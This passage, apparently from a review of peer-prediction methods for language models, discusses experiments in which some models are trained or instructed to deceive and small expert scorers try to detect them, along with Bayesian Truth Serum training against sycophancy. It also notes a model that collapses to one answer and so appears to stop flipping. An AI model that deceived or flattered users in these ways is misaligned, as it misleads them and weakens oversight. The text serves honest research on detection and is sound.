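With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε on average by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. This version averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm.

Suppose that one answer can at most double or halve the probability of another, and that two priors never differ by more than a factor of two. The formula then requires nearly 900 participants and as many experts for yes/no questions with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even then, the permitted gain of 0.1 exceeds the 0.032 that an honest rater earned from mutual information in the earlier example about tactful replies. One term in the proof also contains ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise the required numbers further. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain why it worked.

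The guarantee also holds only on average across the population, so it may not protect a participant with unusual beliefs. In the example of blunt and gentle replies, adding more raters with the same mix of tastes didn't help group B. Neither theorem covers collusion.

### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions with known answers in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate.

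To reverse this, the researchers had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer the questions, with one copy instructed to deceive. An expert with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers to favour the high-scoring ones. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. It recovered less when an LLM judge chose the better answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

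This shows that a very small expert can help separate honest answers from deceptive ones when most participants are honest. It is weaker evidence that a model trained to maximise the score would stay honest. The researchers fixed the pairs in advance, so the model couldn't try new answers and find ones that exploited the expert's mistakes.

### When the participants are stronger than the expert

In other tests, the participants were copies of one model, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. The scores separated the honest copies from the deceptive ones better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still separated them when the participants were over 100 times its size. LLM judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

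Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because an expert that can solve a problem alone doesn't need the source's answer to predict the target's. A weaker expert relies on the source, so an honest answer improves its prediction more and a deceptive one worsens it more. The trend also appeared with participants from different model families, and with a model whose training on human feedback had taught it to mislead people.

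The pattern is uneven, however. Across 36 pairings of an expert with participants, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The highest rate came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, the reverse of what the trend would suggest. The lowest came from a 3-billion-parameter expert with 7-billion-parameter participants.

The scores were less reliable as a guide to correctness. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. An LLM judge of the same size reached 0.24. The researchers note that correlations with a yes/no variable tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative sign. When they averaged by subject, the correlation between score and accuracy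 was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

They also varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceivers outscored honest participants once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants usually scored higher, though the results were mixed when three participants deceived. The researchers could replace one participant's honest answer with a deceptive one and score it again, which a scorer can't do with people. With the smaller expert, that participant generally scored lower when it deceived, whatever the others did.

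### The Bayesian Truth Serum against sycophancy

Mytsyk and colleagues used peer prediction to make a model less likely to change its answer to suit the user. They wrote 1,000 true/false questions, each with a user's opinion attached, and used 800 of them for training. The model, SmolLM3-3B, answered each question 64 times and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". They scored the responses with the Bayesian Truth Serum, treating each as if it came from a different rater. Training then made responses more likely if they scored above the group's average.

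The predictions affect which answer training favours. Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true, and 48 of the 64 responses agree. If all the responses predicted 85% agreement, "true" gets an information score of ln(0.75/0.85) = −0.13 and "false" gets ln(0.25/0.15) = +0.51, so "false" scores higher. If they all predicted 60%, "true" gets +0.22 and "false" gets −0.47, so the user's mistake scores higher.

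The researchers prove that if the group is very large and its predictions are optimal, agreeing with the user earns less on average than reporting the model's own answer. They do not prove that training reduces sycophancy. They expected sycophancy to rise at first, while the predictions were still poor. It did in four of their five runs with rewards based on the truth serum, though this could be chance.

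On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the user's opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points. The table compares this reward with others, in percentage points.

| Reward | Change in answers that flip | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 | +13 |
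| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Known correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | +11 | −13 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model eventually gave the same answer to every question in the format used for training. Its flip rate in that format fell by 24 points because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it.

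The Bayesian Truth Serum and the Peer Truth Serum give higher scores for rarer answers. Both versions of Robust BTS reward matching a peer but give no bonus for rarity, even though Robust BTS has the stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the rarity bonus reduces sycophancy. When most responses agree with the user, the bonus can give an honest minority an advantage.

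The prediction score is hard to reconcile with this explanation because it reduced flips by nearly as much as the full reward, even though it doesn't depend on the model's answer. The instructions may have helped, since they told the model that surprisingly common answers earn more. Robust BTS might also have failed because it compares each response with only two others, which makes the reward noisier than one based on all 64.

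The researchers ran each experiment once. On three of the four other models, the flip rate rose by 1 to 3 points. On the fourth, Phi-3, it fell by 9 points, but for that model they had used the correct answers to choose which version of the trained model to test. Ordinary training on examples with known answers reduced SmolLM3's flip rate to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum is useful mainly when the correct answers aren't known.

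### Models that train on one another's answers

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used a similar score to improve mathematical reasoning. Three small models answer a problem in turn, and each sees the answers before its own. The last answer serves as the reference. The score *r* of an earlier response is the amount by which it raises the log-probability that its own model gives to the reference. Each model then trains on its own response, with weight

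1 / (1 + e^(*r*/3))

A response with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with a score of −3 gets 0.73. This weighting is meant to change a model less when it already agrees with the group.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems, without any answer key in training. It is unclear how the weights produce this gain, because the formulas as written make a model more likely to repeat its own response, most strongly for the responses that predict the reference worst. Some of the improvement may come from another step, in which the last model trains on the answer it wrote after seeing the others. The researchers found that ordinary self-training and training on majority answers couldn't account for the gains.

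The models trained on the test problems, without the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains carry over to new problems. Feng and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the answers objectively. They also argue that checking a solution can be easier than finding one, so a model given several attempts may be able to pick the best. But a model given several opinions about tact may have no comparable way to check them.

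### When models make the same mistakes

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling for multiple answers gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute. Mytsyk and colleagues cite this work as a warning that polling can amplify shared misconceptions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this happens. On its benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

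If the errors of *n* estimates have correlation ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, 25 samples from one model are equivalent to about 1.2 independent estimates, and the six models to about 1.9. The formula behind these estimates is only a rough guide for votes, but it shows why repeated sampling adds so little. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

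Polling models can still work when their errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models to choose among 12 solutions to each reasoning problem. On every benchmark that still left room for improvement, agreement between the models was the best way to choose without an answer key, which the paper attributes to less correlated errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a program trained to combine models' forecasts gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to the most accurate individual models.

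Letting models discuss their answers may lead them to become confident in false claims together, as some small models did in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026).

Although peer prediction differs from polling, it counts any bias that two models share, including a shared falsehood, as information. The Bayesian Truth Serum also can't correct a mistake that the whole group expects, because neither the right answer nor the wrong one is then more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's false beliefs.

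### Models and questions of taste

The accuracy results for all three training methods come from questions with known answers. Even the near-zero correlation in the humanities measures agreement with an answer key, so it doesn't show how well the scores would reflect reasonable differences of opinion.

Sycophancy is easier to test without a correct answer, because a scorer can ask a model whether a reply is tactful, then ask again after the user has expressed a view. Mytsyk and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 debate topics. They assigned the model a position and counted how many turns it kept that position while the user disagreed. Across the debates and two other kinds of conversation combined, all five models held out longer on average after training, three of them significantly. But Phi-3 got the highest possible score on the debates, and a model that never changed its position for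 any reason would get the same score. Consistency under pressure therefore doesn't show that an answer reflects what the model would otherwise have judged.

Marking student work is closer to judging tact. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combined three models' marks in several ways, including a variant of the surprisingly popular method. It treats that variant's results as exploratory, and reports that agreement between models and human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. If institutions have different standards, a method that works for one may not work for another.

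None of the three training experiments included human raters, let alone raters from groups with different tastes. Sampling one model many times can't replace them, because it only measures how often that model gives each answer. A model might rate a reply as tactful in 95% of its responses when only 60% of people would agree.

A model with minority tastes could also lose under these scores, as group B did under peer prediction. Suppose three models share group A's tastes on blunt and gentle replies, a fourth shares group B's, and the expert assumes that all four are alike. The fourth model then averages −0.22 if it answers honestly and 0.07 if it reverses its answers. The expert might learn how the fourth model differs by using the three earlier questions in its prompt, but that is a small number of examples.

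Even with fair scores, training might not preserve both views. Qiu and colleagues train a model to favour the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one. If a member of group A honestly calls a reply good and a member of group B honestly calls it bad, the model may learn to avoid one of those answers. To prevent this, the scorer would have to know which group each answer represents, pair answers only within groups, and tell the model which group's view to give.
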